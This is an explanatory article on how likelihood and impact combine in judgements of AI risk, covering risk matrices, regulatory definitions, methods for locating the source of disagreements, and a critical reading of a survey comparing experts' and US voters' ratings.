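# Likelihood and impact in expert and public judgements of AI risk: where disagreements come from and what they imply

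## What likelihood, impact and priority mean

Risk assessment means judging what could go wrong, how probable it is and how bad it would be. Governments, companies and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, where the possible harms range from biased software to the collapse of civilisation, and they disagree about which of these deserve attention first. Some disagree because they differ on how probable a harm is, while others agree on that but differ on how bad it would be.

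A grid engineer might put an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down a national power grid near the bottom of her list of worries. She thinks a total shutdown in winter would kill thousands of people, but she doubts that anyone will manage it because an attacker would have to defeat so many separate systems at once. An emergency planner might put the same attack a little higher, though still well below pandemics. He expects somebody to succeed sooner or later, but he has rehearsed restarting the grid and thinks the power would be back before many people died.

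Both can cite evidence. The UK Cabinet Office's *Cyber attack* scenario, written for the 2023 edition of the country's public risk register, describes a total failure of Great Britain's transmission system. Everyone without a backup generator loses mains power at once, which disrupts phone networks, water, sewage, fuel and gas. A stable "skeletal network" returns within a few days and full supply within about a week, although some critical services might take months. Great Britain has never had a nationwide loss of power, which supports the engineer's view. In support of the other view, NESO, the operator of Britain's energy system, has pointed out that attackers tried to disrupt Poland's energy systems in December 2025. They targeted distributed energy resources, the small power sources scattered across a network.

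### The basic terms

The *event* is what people are judging the probability of, in this case that an AI-enabled attack shuts down the grid. *Likelihood* is the probability that the event happens within a stated period. *Impact* is how much harm the event would cause, and people often call it severity when they grade it in levels. *Expected harm* is likelihood multiplied by impact.

The table below compares the two views using invented numbers. It covers only deaths in the next five years. The third row shows the view of a colleague who agrees with the planner about the attackers and with the engineer about the damage.

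| | Likelihood | Impact if it happens | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1% | 5,000 deaths | 50 deaths |
| Planner | 20% | 500 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Colleague | 20% | 5,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |

The engineer and the planner differ twentyfold on likelihood and tenfold on impact, but the differences nearly cancel, so their overall estimates are within a factor of two and they would probably vote the same way in a meeting. To change their minds, the colleague, who thinks both are complacent, would have to bring evidence about attackers to the engineer and evidence about blackouts to the planner.

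The impact figure in a calculation like this is an average. The planner's 500 deaths might stand for a 90% chance of 50 deaths and a 10% chance of 4,550, which is a very different belief from being sure of 500. Both likelihood and impact also depend on how the event is defined. If the event is "an attacker gets into the grid's control systems", the blackout becomes one of its consequences, and some of the engineer's doubt moves from her likelihood estimate to her impact estimate, even though her beliefs haven't changed.

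*Priority* is how much attention or money a person thinks a risk deserves compared with others. It usually depends largely on expected harm, and official bodies often start from a chart of its two components, likelihood and impact.

### How to read a risk matrix

A *risk matrix* is a chart that plots risks by likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Its designers divide each axis into bands, typically three to eight according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, and each cell combines one likelihood band with one impact band.

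The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) sorts risks into five bands of likelihood and five of impact. The likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The impact bands are minor, limited, moderate, significant and catastrophic. A pandemic from a still unknown pathogen is rated 5–25% and catastrophic. Cyberattacks on infrastructure are in the same likelihood band but rank below the pandemic because their impact is rated moderate. A national power outage is also rated catastrophic, but it ranks below the pandemic because the government calls its likelihood low.

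People need to know what the labels on the axes mean before they can usefully disagree with them. "Moderate", for example, can describe more harm than the word suggests. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, that rating for a cyberattack on data centres, one of the register's new scenarios, means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and a cost in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

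The likelihood figures also depend on a time period and a scenario. The British percentages cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. A flood and a cyberattack in the same column are therefore not equally likely in any given year. The percentages also refer to a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk after assessors exclude very unlikely extremes. Somebody who thinks small attacks on infrastructure are nearly certain can therefore accept a figure of 5–25% for the reasonable worst case without contradiction.

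The UK Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023) explains the scales and the grouping of risks in the earlier edition. Both scales are logarithmic, and each step along the likelihood axis means roughly a fivefold increase. The assessors grouped some sensitive risks and plotted each group at the average of its members. The grid attack was one of these risks, so its dot stood for several kinds of attack on infrastructure, and the engineer and the planner could not have settled their argument by looking it up.

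Some matrices print a score in each cell. *Risk matrix*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), multiplies the number of the likelihood band by the number of the impact band. Scores range from 1 to 25, and 20 or more counts as extreme. The band numbers are only ranks, so the score doesn't measure expected harm. On the British scale, for example, moving from the first likelihood band to the second would double the score, while the probability would rise about fivefold. This mismatch is one of several known flaws of risk matrices.

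AI itself has no dot on the British matrix. The government classes it as a chronic risk, a long-running challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method. According to the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, chronic risks can raise both the likelihood and the impact of sudden emergencies. On this approach, AI matters mostly through its effect on those emergencies. The 2026 guide gives cyberattacks as an example, since AI can automate them, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry.

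### The definitions in law and standards

The official texts on AI risk use the same two judgements. Article 3 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, defines risk as a "combination" of how probable it is that harm occurs and how severe the harm would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left this definition unchanged, as the mark-up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows.

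The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which it is now revising. *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's first chapter, defines risk as a "composite measure of an event's probability of occurring" and of the "magnitude or degree of the consequences", which can be good or bad. For harmful events, risk depends on how much harm the event would do and how likely it is.

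Neither text requires multiplying likelihood by impact. The terms "combination", "composite" and "function" do not specify a formula. Multiplying the two to get expected harm is only the most common choice.

NIST attaches the probability to the event, whereas the AI Act attaches it to the harm. The planner believes that a blackout is fairly likely but would probably cause few deaths. In NIST's terms, he rates the blackout as high in likelihood and low in impact. In the Act's terms, he could express the same opinion by saying that serious harm is improbable. His belief that few people would die can therefore count as a judgement of impact or of probability, depending on the definition.

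Research on AI risk has the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to spread their probability for each of 24 AI risks over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new measures against AI risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. Each of those figures is a probability of harm in the AI Act's sense, which already combines the chance of the event with the damage that follows, so the figure alone doesn't show whether an expert thinks like the engineer or the planner. The full spread of answers is more informative, because the experts also put a lot of probability on intermediate levels of harm, which Saeri, Graham and colleagues interpret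 as doubt "about the magnitude of harm rather than its occurrence".

The third text, ISO 31000, is a set of guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that covers risk of every kind. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Likelihood and impact appear in a note to this definition, according to which people usually express risk through its sources, potential events, their consequences and their likelihood.

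ISO 31000's clauses on criteria and evaluation leave each organisation to decide in advance how it will define and measure likelihood and consequences, how it will determine the level of risk, and how much risk it is willing to take. The organisation then compares the results of its analysis with those criteria, and may decide to do nothing further, consider ways of treating the risk, study it more, keep existing controls or reconsider its objectives. Saeri and colleagues describe the standard as advising organisations to rank risks by likelihood-weighted impact and to spend effort in proportion to expected harm, but these clauses contain no such rule. Two organisations could follow the standard faithfully, agree on every probability and consequence, and still rank the same risks differently. The standard lists changing the likelihood and changing the consequences as separate options for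 treating a risk. A successor, ISO's *Risk management* (2026), reached the committee-draft stage in January.

### What else goes into priority

ISO's criteria can reflect values, resources and time, and NIST likewise does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. At least four considerations besides expected harm affect how people rank a risk.

One is tractability, meaning how much of the harm a given effort would remove. If one risk has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths and an affordable programme would cut it by 5%, spending the money there would save 50 lives. If the same money would halve a second risk with an expected harm of 200 deaths, spending it there would save 100. Saeri and colleagues explored a version of this question by asking their experts for a second set of estimates, assuming that organisations and governments adopt pragmatic mitigations. Only five of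 the 18 risks then stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe. Using the same estimates, one person might start with the 13 risks that dropped below 10%, because spending on them seems to work, while another might start with the remaining five, because they need new ideas.

Time horizon affects both how likely a harm is and how much people care about it. A steady chance of 1% a year comes to a little under 10% over a decade and about 63% over a century, and some people give less weight to harm that is far off. If no period is stated, one person may take "likely" to mean this year while another takes it to mean this century. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) deals with this by assessing risks separately for 2026, the period to 2028 and the period to 2036, using a survey of more than 1,300 experts.

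People also care about who bears the harm. NIST warns that the communities an AI system may hurt are not always its users. Saeri's experts thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable, and assigned most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators. A total number of deaths or dollars doesn't show who is harmed or who is responsible. The British assessors gather evidence on vulnerable groups in addition to the impacts they score, and their scores focus on harm inside the UK even when the event happens abroad. Someone who gives equal weight to foreigners will rank the same risks differently.

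The last is aversion to irreversible loss. Engineers can learn from a blackout once it ends, but a permanent loss allows no second attempt, and many people would give up more to avoid it than expected harm alone would justify. The AI Act gives permanence some legal weight by listing a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure as a serious incident. A grid failure that engineers repair within a week might not qualify under that wording, though it would qualify under another item on the list if it caused a single death. Permanence is also hard to place on a severity scale. The scale that Saeri and colleagues used puts "authoritarian lock-in", a tyranny that nobody can later undo, on the same top level as a million deaths, and they concede that it might belong nearer to 100 million. People can count permanence as part of the impact or as a separate reason for concern,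 and those who choose differently will seem to disagree about impact, though they may not.

The European Parliament's draft of the AI Act, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, defined a "significant risk" by its probability and severity, the intensity and duration of its effects, and whom it could affect. Article 3 of the final Act has no such definition.

The engineer and the planner could therefore agree on both numbers and still rank the grid attack differently, because one of them thinks the problem more tractable or cares more about the next two years. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) surveyed AI experts and US voters about both likelihood and impact. It argues that disagreements about likelihood call for studying a risk's causes, and disagreements about impact for studying its effects.

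## How to find the source of a disagreement about priority

The advice from Gruetzemacher and colleagues only helps people who know whether they disagree about likelihood or about impact. Many don't, because they argue about whether a risk is "serious" or "urgent", and those words mix the two. They can usually find out in a few minutes by working in a fixed order:

1. They write down one event and one period, precisely enough that an outsider could later check whether the event happened.
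2. Each person gives a probability that the event happens in that period.
3. Each person assumes that the event has happened and estimates the harm.
4. They compare the two probabilities, then the two estimates of harm, and only then multiply.

The written description of the event should specify a unit of harm, such as deaths or dollars, and an assumption about policy. If one person imagines today's safeguards and the other imagines stricter ones, their numbers will differ and neither will know why. Writing the answers down privately also helps, since a general dread of the technology can push up both ratings.

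People most often go wrong at the third step. Someone who gives the event a 1% chance, and would expect 100,000 deaths if it happened, might write down 1,000 because the event seems far-fetched. This counts their doubt twice and makes their expected harm a hundred times too low.

### A worked example

Suppose A and B sit on the board of a charity, and A wants to spend far more than B does on preventing engineered pandemics. They write down a specific event: somebody uses AI to engineer a pathogen and releases it before the end of 2031. A gives this a 20% chance and expects 1,000,000 deaths if it happens. B gives it a 1% chance and expects 100,000 deaths. (These numbers are invented.) A's expected harm is therefore 200,000 deaths and B's is 1,000. This 200-fold difference is the product of a 20-fold difference in likelihood and a 10-fold difference in impact.

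To say how much of the gap comes from each, they need shares that add up to 100%, but the factors multiply. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

log 200 = log 20 + log 10

2.30 = 1.30 + 1.00

Likelihood accounts for 1.30 of the 2.30, or about 57% of the gap, and impact accounts for the other 43%. These shares are the same for logarithms to any base. A and B should probably discuss likelihood first, but even if they came to agree on it, they would still differ by a factor of 10 over impact.

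People who prefer not to use logarithms can use a swap test instead, in which each person keeps their own estimate of the impact but adopts the other's estimate of the likelihood.

| | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's own view | 20% | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| B's own view | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| A with B's likelihood | 1% | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| B with A's likelihood | 20% | 100,000 | 20,000 |

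After A and B swap likelihood estimates, B is more worried than A. When one person starts with higher estimates of both likelihood and impact, this swap reverses the order only if the two people differ more on likelihood than on impact. If A and B had disagreed more about impact, A would still be more worried, and if they had disagreed only about impact, the swap would have changed nothing.

The swap can also show which question is a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change a person's view of the larger question. Say B would vote for the pandemic programme if expected deaths were above 15,000. Adopting A's likelihood would raise B's estimate to 20,000, which is enough, but adopting A's impact would raise it only to 10,000. Either change would be enough if the threshold were 5,000, and neither would be enough alone if it were 50,000. The question that accounts for more of the gap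 is therefore a good place to start, but it doesn't always decide the vote.

If we split the gap in deaths, which is 199,000, the share due to likelihood depends on which estimate A changes first. If A first moves to B's likelihood, the total falls by 190,000, so likelihood seems to explain 95% of the gap. If A first moves to B's impact and then to B's likelihood, the likelihood step removes only 19,000, or about 10%.

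Banks face this problem when their forecasts of loan losses turn out wrong, because they calculate expected loss by multiplying the amount owed, the probability of default and the share lost in a default. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites*, trace the problem to the part of the gap that exists only because both factors differ, which is attributed entirely to whichever factor the analyst changes first. They describe two solutions. The first averages over every possible order (the Shapley value, from game theory), which for A and B gives 53% likelihood and 47% impact. The second uses logarithms and gives the 57% and 43% above. The logarithmic split suits this purpose better because people who disagree about rare events tend to differ by multiples.

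The method breaks down in two situations. If B gives a probability of exactly zero, its logarithm is undefined. Mei and Lin replace zeros with a tiny number and try several values to see how much the answer changes. For B, using one in a million would make likelihood 84% of the gap, and one in a billion would make it 89%, so likelihood accounts for most of the gap with either value, though its exact share is arbitrary. Percentages are also useless when the differences point in opposite directions, as they did for the grid engineer and the emergency planner. The planner's estimate was twenty times higher for likelihood and ten times lower for impact, which gives shares of 432% and minus 332%. In such cases it is better to report the two factors and their directions.

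### Where the event ends and the impact begins

Rewording the event moved some of the grid engineer's doubt from likelihood to impact, and it can move a whole disagreement in the same way. Suppose A and B both give an AI-enabled shutdown of the power grid a 10% chance. A thinks a shutdown would have a 50% chance of causing mass deaths, and B thinks the chance is 2%. For simplicity, assume that mass deaths means 10,000 deaths and that otherwise nobody dies. A and B could define the event as either "a shutdown" or "a shutdown with mass deaths".

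| Event as written | A's likelihood | B's likelihood | A's impact | B's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 10% | 10% | 5,000 deaths | 200 deaths |
| Shutdown with mass deaths | 5% | 0.2% | 10,000 deaths | 10,000 deaths |

Expected harm is 500 deaths for A and 20 for B in both rows, a 25-fold difference. This difference comes entirely from impact when the event is worded as a shutdown, and entirely from likelihood when the longer wording is used.

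If disagreements about likelihood call for research on causes, then under the longer wording A and B would study how attackers get into control systems, which they already agree on. Under either wording, they need to know whether hospitals, water and heating would keep working without mains power.

A and B can find the source of their disagreement by writing out the chain of steps and estimating the probability of each, given that the previous step has happened. For the grid, the chain might run from an attempted attack to a successful one, then to a shutdown that lasts more than a few days, then to mass deaths. A and B will find that they disagree about one particular step, and it will be the same step wherever they draw the line between event and impact. They still have to draw that line, and the start of the blackout is a sensible place because anyone can observe it and different people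 are responsible before and after it. Security teams try to prevent the shutdown, and emergency services deal with what follows.

Overlapping risks cause similar confusion in surveys. Saeri and colleagues listed "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" as separate risks, but they acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong to both. Two experts with the same fear might therefore record it under different risks and appear to disagree.

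### Why one figure for impact is not enough

So far A and B have each given a single number for the harm. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, engineers who worked on nuclear plant safety, argued in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) that no single number can describe a risk. They start from three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? An analyst answers them with a list of scenarios, which should not overlap, and gives the probability and damage for each. Risk is then the set of triplets {(s, p, x)}, where s is a scenario, p its probability and x the damage.

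The analyst then sorts the list by damage and adds up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. This gives, for each amount of damage, the probability of at least that much. Kaplan and Garrick call the graph of these probabilities a risk curve. They think defining risk as "probability times consequence" is misleading, because it would treat a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance as the same.

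The curve can reveal disagreements that the four-step procedure misses. Suppose A and B both give an event a 10% chance, and both expect 2,440 deaths on average if it happens. They still disagree about how likely each death toll is. A's average comes from a 6% chance of 100 deaths, a 3.8% chance of 1,000 and a 0.2% chance of 100,000. B's comes from a 4% chance of 100 deaths, a 4% chance of 1,000 and a 2% chance of 10,000.

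| Deaths | A's probability | B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 or more | 10% | 10% |
| 1,000 or more | 4% | 6% |
| 10,000 or more | 0.2% | 2% |
| 100,000 or more | 0.2% | 0% |

B thinks a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths is ten times as likely as A does, but A takes seriously a disaster on a scale that B rules out. They would want different stockpiles and hospitals, even though both their estimates give an expected harm of 244 deaths.

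The third step of the procedure therefore works better if each person spreads their probability over several levels of harm, as Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to do, though people should still give the likelihood of the event separately. Reducing the answers to an average loses the extra information. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the same experts' answers, illustrates its scoring with a risk that has a 5% chance of catastrophe and scores 2.55 on a scale from 1 to 5. A risk with a 39% chance of catastrophe and otherwise negligible harm would get almost the same score.

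No list of scenarios is complete, so Kaplan and Garrick add a category called "other" for scenarios nobody has thought of. They would estimate its probability from evidence, as they would for any other scenario, starting with the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. Two people may agree about every listed scenario and differ only about this category, in which case no amount of detail about the listed scenarios will resolve their disagreement.

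Kaplan and Garrick also separate how often something would happen over many trials from how sure a person is about that frequency. An analyst who isn't sure draws a family of curves, each with a level of confidence. Two people can both say 1%, one based on decades of records and the other as a rough guess. A single new incident should barely change the first person's estimate, but it could change the second's a lot. Paté-Cornell (2025) still takes Kaplan and Garrick's basic approach, citing their work and describing risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes.

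### What goes wrong on a risk matrix

Many organisations would skip all this and ask A and B to place the risk on a matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, raised four objections to doing so:

- Matrices have poor resolution. A typical one can correctly and clearly rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and very different risks can end up with the same rating.
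- Users can give a higher rating to a smaller risk.
- The categories can't tell an organisation how best to divide its money among countermeasures.
- The ratings require subjective judgement, especially when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may give opposite ratings to the same risk.

An example of Cox's illustrates the second objection. Krisper (2021) works through it in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, using a matrix from an American military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably get the top rating for frequency. The one-ounce leak is rated negligible in severity and therefore medium risk overall, while the ten-pound leak is rated marginal or critical and therefore high risk. But the one-ounce leaks add up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, so an engineer who followed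 the ratings would first fix the machine that loses less fuel.

Redrawing the cells can't remove the problem entirely. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post on the mathematics, points out that risks with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a higher probability has to go with a lower impact. The cells have vertical and horizontal edges, so the curves always cut through them. Cox therefore required only that every risk in a red cell be larger than every risk in a green one. Even this rules out red cells in the bottom row, where the probabilities go down to zero. Estimates of 0.1% and one in a million for the collapse of civilisation would both fall in the lowest band of the British matrix, although they differ a thousandfold.

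Cox criticizes risk matrices most harshly for how they rate sets of risks in which the likelier ones do less damage. If likelihood and severity always add up to the same total, their product is largest when they are equal and smallest when one is high and the other low. A simple matrix may reverse this order by rating the lopsided risks as medium and the balanced ones as low. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because a coin toss would do better. AI risks may come close to this pattern, since both experts and voters told Gruetzemacher and colleagues that existential risks were less likely but more damaging than others.

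It is less clear how often this causes trouble in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (2015), Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested the idea on twelve infections that people can catch from blood transfusions in Canada. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires. Even so, the matrix separated the low risks from the medium ones correctly, and the researchers produced a wrong ranking only after adding four artificial data points. But they also found that the "low" category contained risks that differed a thousandfold. They would keep the matrix as an aid to decisions, whereas Krisper would replace it with fully quantitative methods. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes fixing the matrix by starting from probabilistic forecasts of how severe a hazard or its impact will be.

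The bands are the main drawback of using a matrix to find the source of a disagreement. On the British scale, estimates of 6% and 24% fall in the same likelihood band, which hides a fourfold difference, while estimates of 4% and 6% fall in different bands, which makes a small difference look important. A matrix is good enough for choosing which risks to discuss, but A and B should use their original numbers when they discuss them.

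### Disagreements that remain

Like the engineer and the planner, A and B may agree on every number and still set different priorities. Kaplan and Garrick thought that two rational people with the same evidence must assess a risk identically, but they didn't claim that both would feel the same about it. When two risk curves cross, as in the table of deaths above, neither risk is simply larger. People can still rank the two by deciding how bad each level of damage is and averaging, but this loses much of the information in the curves.

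A fourth question, drawn from Wall's *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (2011), is how A and B feel about the likely outcomes. In Wall's example, a decision-maker looks at a simulated range of costs from earthquakes over 20 years, treats any cost above a reference point as a loss, and gives losses much more weight than gains. The risk counts as significant when the reference point is 20 but not when it is above about 27.8, although the range of costs is the same. To check for this kind of difference, A and B can each rank several risks using one agreed set of figures. If their rankings differ when they assume the same costs and remedies, more evidence about likelihood or impact is unlikely to help.

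The procedure can also miss a disagreement about timing, because it fixes a single period. A and B can repeat it with a longer one. If B gives the pandemic a 1% chance by 2031 but a 20% chance by 2060, they mostly disagree about when it will come, which is still a question of likelihood. If they agree for every period, they may still discount the future differently. Someone who discounts harm by 3% a year counts a death 30 years from now as about 0.4 of a death today, while someone who doesn't discount counts it in full.

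The remaining source is tractability. Kaplan and Garrick argued that nobody can call a risk acceptable without looking at the options and their costs, so A and B should also estimate how much of the harm the proposed programme would prevent.

Even good estimates of that kind don't produce a simple ranking. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) shows that working down a priority list can fail to select the best set of measures when their uncertain benefits are correlated. Suppose the charity can fund two of three measures, any one of which would stop the pandemic if it worked. Two of them have a 60% chance of working, but both rely on the same detection method and will succeed or fail together. The third has an independent 50% chance. Funding the top two gives a 60% chance of success, while funding one of them and the third gives 80%. A and B could agree about the pandemic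 and each measure's chances but still vote for different pairs, because only one of them believes the detection-based measures would fail together.

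## A survey that asked experts and voters both questions

Most surveys about AI ask people how concerned they are. In a 2023 poll of about a thousand US voters by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, 81% were very or extremely concerned about someone using AI to hack their personal data, and 50% about AI causing human extinction. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews many such polls and points out that the answers are ambiguous, because people may be taking into account how likely they think the risk is, or only saying how they would feel if it happened.

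A few researchers have asked about likelihood and impact separately. In a 2018 survey, 2,000 Americans rated 15 global risks over the next ten years, including "harmful consequences of AI". According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's *Appendix C*, they gave it an average likelihood of 45%, tied with synthetic biology for the lowest. Its average impact was 2.29 on a scale where 2 meant moderate, and only climate change scored lower. But "harmful consequences of AI" could mean anything from a biased hiring tool to the end of civilisation, so it's hard to know what people were rating. Gruetzemacher and colleagues split AI into 18 more specific risks and asked both experts and voters about likelihood and impact.

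### Who answered and what they rated

The survey ran in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers invited 8,000 authors of machine-learning papers, and 118 (about 1.5%) completed it. The researchers compared these experts with 396 registered US voters.

Because the response rate was so low, the experts who answered may differ from those who didn't. The real gap between experts and voters is larger than the measured one if researchers who worry about AI were more likely to answer, and smaller if those annoyed by talk of AI catastrophe were. The sample size also makes the results for any single risk less precise than averages over many risks. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between the two groups' averages on one risk would have a margin of error of about plus or minus five points.

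Machine learning expertise is also more relevant to likelihood than to impact. People who publish on machine learning should know more than most voters about what AI systems can do, which helps in judging whether an attack or accident could happen. But they have no special knowledge of how many people a biological attack would kill or how long a financial crisis would last. An epidemiologist or a central banker could judge those better.

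The 18 risks fell into seven classes, including existential, misuse, economic and ethical risks. The risks included human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, information warfare, economic instability, monopolies, loss of privacy and discrimination. Respondents rated each risk's likelihood on one slider and its impact on another.

Dreksler and colleagues describe the likelihood ratings as covering the next decade or two, which is vague enough that two people with the same beliefs could give different answers.

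### What the two groups answered

Voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood (β = 0.306) and impact (β = 0.649). The regression coefficient β measures how much higher voters' ratings were across all the risks. Other researchers mostly cite the survey for this result. For example, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) cites it as evidence that the public considers these risks "both more likely and more impactful". Newer surveys that ask different questions don't all find the same pattern.

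Experts and voters both rated existential risks as less likely but more harmful than economic or ethical risks. Their ratings differed especially on the impact of misuse and the likelihood of existential risks, both of which voters rated much higher than experts did.

Dreksler and colleagues report that voters gave eight risks a likelihood above 50%: information warfare, loss of privacy, economic instability, deterioration of knowledge, monopolies, terrorist use of AI weapons, cyberattacks and discrimination. The risks voters rated highest for impact were terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction, the collapse of civilisation, terrorist use of AI weapons and extinction. Only terrorist use of AI weapons is on both lists.

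Dreksler and colleagues also multiplied voters' average likelihood rating by their average impact rating for each risk. The product was notably high for information warfare, cyberattacks, terrorist use of AI weapons, deterioration of knowledge, loss of privacy and economic instability. Extinction did not have a notably high product, even though voters had rated it among the most harmful risks.

The slider largely determines this ranking, even though it looks like a ranking by expected harm. Suppose impact runs from 0 to 100, and a voter gives extinction 100 and loss of privacy 60. Extinction then counts for only 1.7 times as much as loss of privacy, however much worse she thinks it is. If she also thinks loss of privacy is more than 1.7 times as likely, it will rank higher. She may not believe that loss of privacy is the greater expected harm, but she had no way to say that extinction would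 be a million times worse.

A smaller problem is that multiplying averages understates the group's concern whenever the people who think a risk is more likely also think it is worse. For example, one voter might give a risk a likelihood of 90% and an impact of 90, and another might give it 10% and 10. The averages are 50% and 50, and their product is 25. The voters' own products are 81 and 1, which average 41.

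The survey also found that voters wanted slower AI development than experts did. This fits their higher ratings, though people might also want a slower pace because they expect little benefit from AI. Both groups preferred international oversight to leaving national governments or companies to manage the risks.

Other American polls from the same year had broadly similar results. According to Dreksler and colleagues, 41% of US voters in a July 2023 poll preferred international regulation of AI and 24% preferred national regulation, while 23% were unsure. In another poll that month, 82% agreed that technology executives can't be trusted to regulate the industry themselves. Americans may still have little faith in existing international bodies, since in 2018 only 28% of US adults were confident that the United Nations would manage AI in the public's best interests.

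### What the researchers infer

Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that researchers study an event's causes when people disagree about its likelihood, and its downstream effects when they disagree about its impact. Downstream effects are the chain of consequences from the event to the final harm.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' main recommendation, given in the abstract, is that policy may best "assuage collective concerns" by trying to "more carefully balance mitigation efforts across all classes" of societal-scale risk. They think this would in effect end the debate between people who want to focus on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, and those who want to focus on future catastrophes. They also say the results show how hard it will be to build a consensus.

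The ratings partly support this recommendation. If both groups see existential risks as worse but less likely than ethical ones, neither group's answers justify ignoring either class. But the stated aim is to reduce people's concern, which isn't the same as reducing harm. A government could calm the public by spending on risks that people overrate. It is also unclear what a balance would be, since equal budgets for the two classes would buy very different amounts of safety.

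Taken at face value, the advice on research implies that researchers should mostly study downstream effects, because the survey's overall gap was larger for impact than for likelihood. It also implies that they should do the same for misuse but study causes for existential risks.

### Was the gap mainly about impact?

The coefficient for impact is about twice that for likelihood, but the two can be compared only if they are in the same units. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used brms, a statistics package for Bayesian regression, but they don't state which model produced these two coefficients. They also report t values, which usually come from ordinary rather than Bayesian regression.

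The coefficients may be in standard deviations. If so, voters' ratings would be about 0.3 standard deviations higher than experts' on likelihood and 0.65 higher on impact. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen voter would give a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen expert about 59% of the time, and a higher impact about 68% of the time. With no gap, both figures would be 50%. On this reading, many experts are more worried than many voters.

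The unit could also be log odds. Coretta and Bürkner (2025), in *Bayesian beta regressions with brms in R*, explain that beta regression, a method for answers between 0 and 1, produces coefficients in this unit. The log odds of something with probability p are the logarithm of p / (1 − p). To interpret a coefficient, one converts the experts' rating into log odds, adds the coefficient, and converts the total x back with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−x). For example, an expert rating of 50% has log odds of zero, so adding the coefficient of 0.306 would give a voter likelihood rating of 1 / (1 + e^−0.306), or 57.6%.

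The table applies this to three ratings, treating both sliders as running from 0 to 100.

| Experts' rating | Voters' rating for likelihood | Voters' rating for impact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.1 | 17.5 |
| 50 | 57.6 | 65.7 |
| 80 | 84.5 | 88.4 |

The groups probably differed more in how they rated impact than in how they rated likelihood. Under both readings, the two gaps are in the same kind of unit, and the gap in impact ratings is larger. If the coefficients are simply in slider points, though, they are comparable only if the two sliders had the same range.

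This doesn't mean that most of their disagreement about expected harm comes from impact. Working that out for A and B on the charity's board required estimates in deaths, but the survey's ratings are positions on a slider. To do the same here, someone would have to decide how much more harm a rating of 66 represents than a rating of 50.

On the log-odds reading, if harm is proportional to the impact rating, voters would see a risk that experts rate at 50 on both sliders as 1.15 times as likely and 1.31 times as harmful as experts do. Impact would then account for about two thirds of the gap. If every 20 points on the impact slider instead stood for a tenfold increase in harm, voters would see the risk as about six times as harmful, and impact would account for more than 90% of the gap.

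How much of the gap comes from likelihood also depends on how likely the risk is. If experts gave a risk a likelihood of 1%, voters would give it about 1.35%. If harm is proportional to the impact rating and the impact ratings are the same as before, likelihood would account for slightly more than half of the gap. With the same two coefficients, the disagreement can therefore be mostly about impact for common risks but split almost evenly between likelihood and impact for rare ones.

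Gruetzemacher and colleagues didn't define the labels on the impact slider, so respondents had to guess how much harm each one meant. In a later study, Saeri and colleagues defined each level of harm. MIT FutureTech lists these definitions for ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to loss of privacy. For money, the lowest level means direct losses below $10,000, and the highest starts at $100 billion. The three levels in between therefore cover a ten-million-fold range, or roughly 200-fold each on average. Two people who choose adjacent levels may disagree widely about the harm, but readers can use the definitions to estimate by how much.

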